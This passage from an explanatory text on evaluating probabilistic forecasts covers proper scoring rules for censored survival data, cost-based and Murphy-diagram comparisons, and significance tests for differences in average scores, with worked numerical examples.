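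Rindt and colleagues proved that the logarithmic score has a proper version for censored data. It uses the predicted density at the time of death for patients who died, and the predicted probability of surviving beyond the last contact for the others. With this version, all 60 survivors in the example count as having survived the first year, and the best forecast is 0.40. Yanagisawa proposed proper extensions of the Brier score and the ranked probability score in 2023.

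*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five simulated forecasters. One has the most information and always gives the correct distribution, while another has the same information but is too pessimistic. The CRPS and the logarithmic score rank the forecasters correctly. An improper linear score puts the pessimist first, and the differences between forecasters are statistically significant. A significance test can't correct for an improper score, because it only confirms that the wrong ranking is not due to chance.

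### Starting from the decision

*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends that a decision-maker who knows what bad forecasts cost use a score that reflects those costs. For a yes-or-no decision, the costs determine the threshold, as they did for the road crew. A farmer who loses 19 times as much by failing to protect a crop from frost as by protecting it needlessly has a threshold of 0.05, and can compare forecasters by the losses their forecasts would have caused at that threshold. The same idea underlies decision-aware training and the tailored losses of Buja and colleagues.

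Someone who publishes forecasts for the general public may not know the users' costs. For a yes-or-no event, a useful tool is then a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's average loss against the decision threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every proper score. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) studies the corresponding relation for forecasts of a mean. If the curves cross, as they do for the forecasts of 0.001 and 0.15, the diagram shows which users each forecaster serves better.

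For more complicated outcomes, it helps to report scores that respond to different errors. Landsgesell and colleagues found that scores based on densities tend to agree more with each other than with energy scores, so one from each group gives more information than two from the same group. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* advises choosing scores before looking at the results, since anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the score that favours a preferred forecaster. Patton also recommends telling forecasters which scores will be used, because those with imperfect models need to know which errors to avoid.

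### Testing a difference in average scores

A difference between two average scores could still be due to luck. The standard check, which Diebold and Mariano introduced, takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each occasion and divides the average difference by its standard error. If the forecasters were equally good, a ratio above about 2 or below about -2 would be unusual. Taking differences removes much of the noise from occasions that are hard for both forecasters.

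Suppose the average difference over 365 days is 0.025 and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the days are independent, the standard error is 0.0105 and the ratio is 2.4. But weather persists, so a forecaster who does badly today will often do badly tomorrow, and the standard error must account for this correlation. If the correlation between successive differences is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the standard error rises to 0.018 and the ratio falls to 1.4, which is weak evidence.

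*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) develops tests for models that may be wrong and whose parameters are estimated from limited data. The comparison includes the effect of estimation error, so a simple method can beat a correct model that is hard to estimate. Someone who tries many scores and reports the one with the largest ratio will find spurious differences. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) provides a test that covers a family of losses at once. In simulations with samples of realistic size, this test works well, while existing methods break down as the number of losses grows.

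A sound test does not determine which score to use. If an event has a probability of 0.05 on each of 1,000 independent days, a forecaster who says 0.15 every day should beat one who says 0.001 by about 2.7 standard errors under the logarithmic score, but lose by about 3.7 standard errors under the Brier score.
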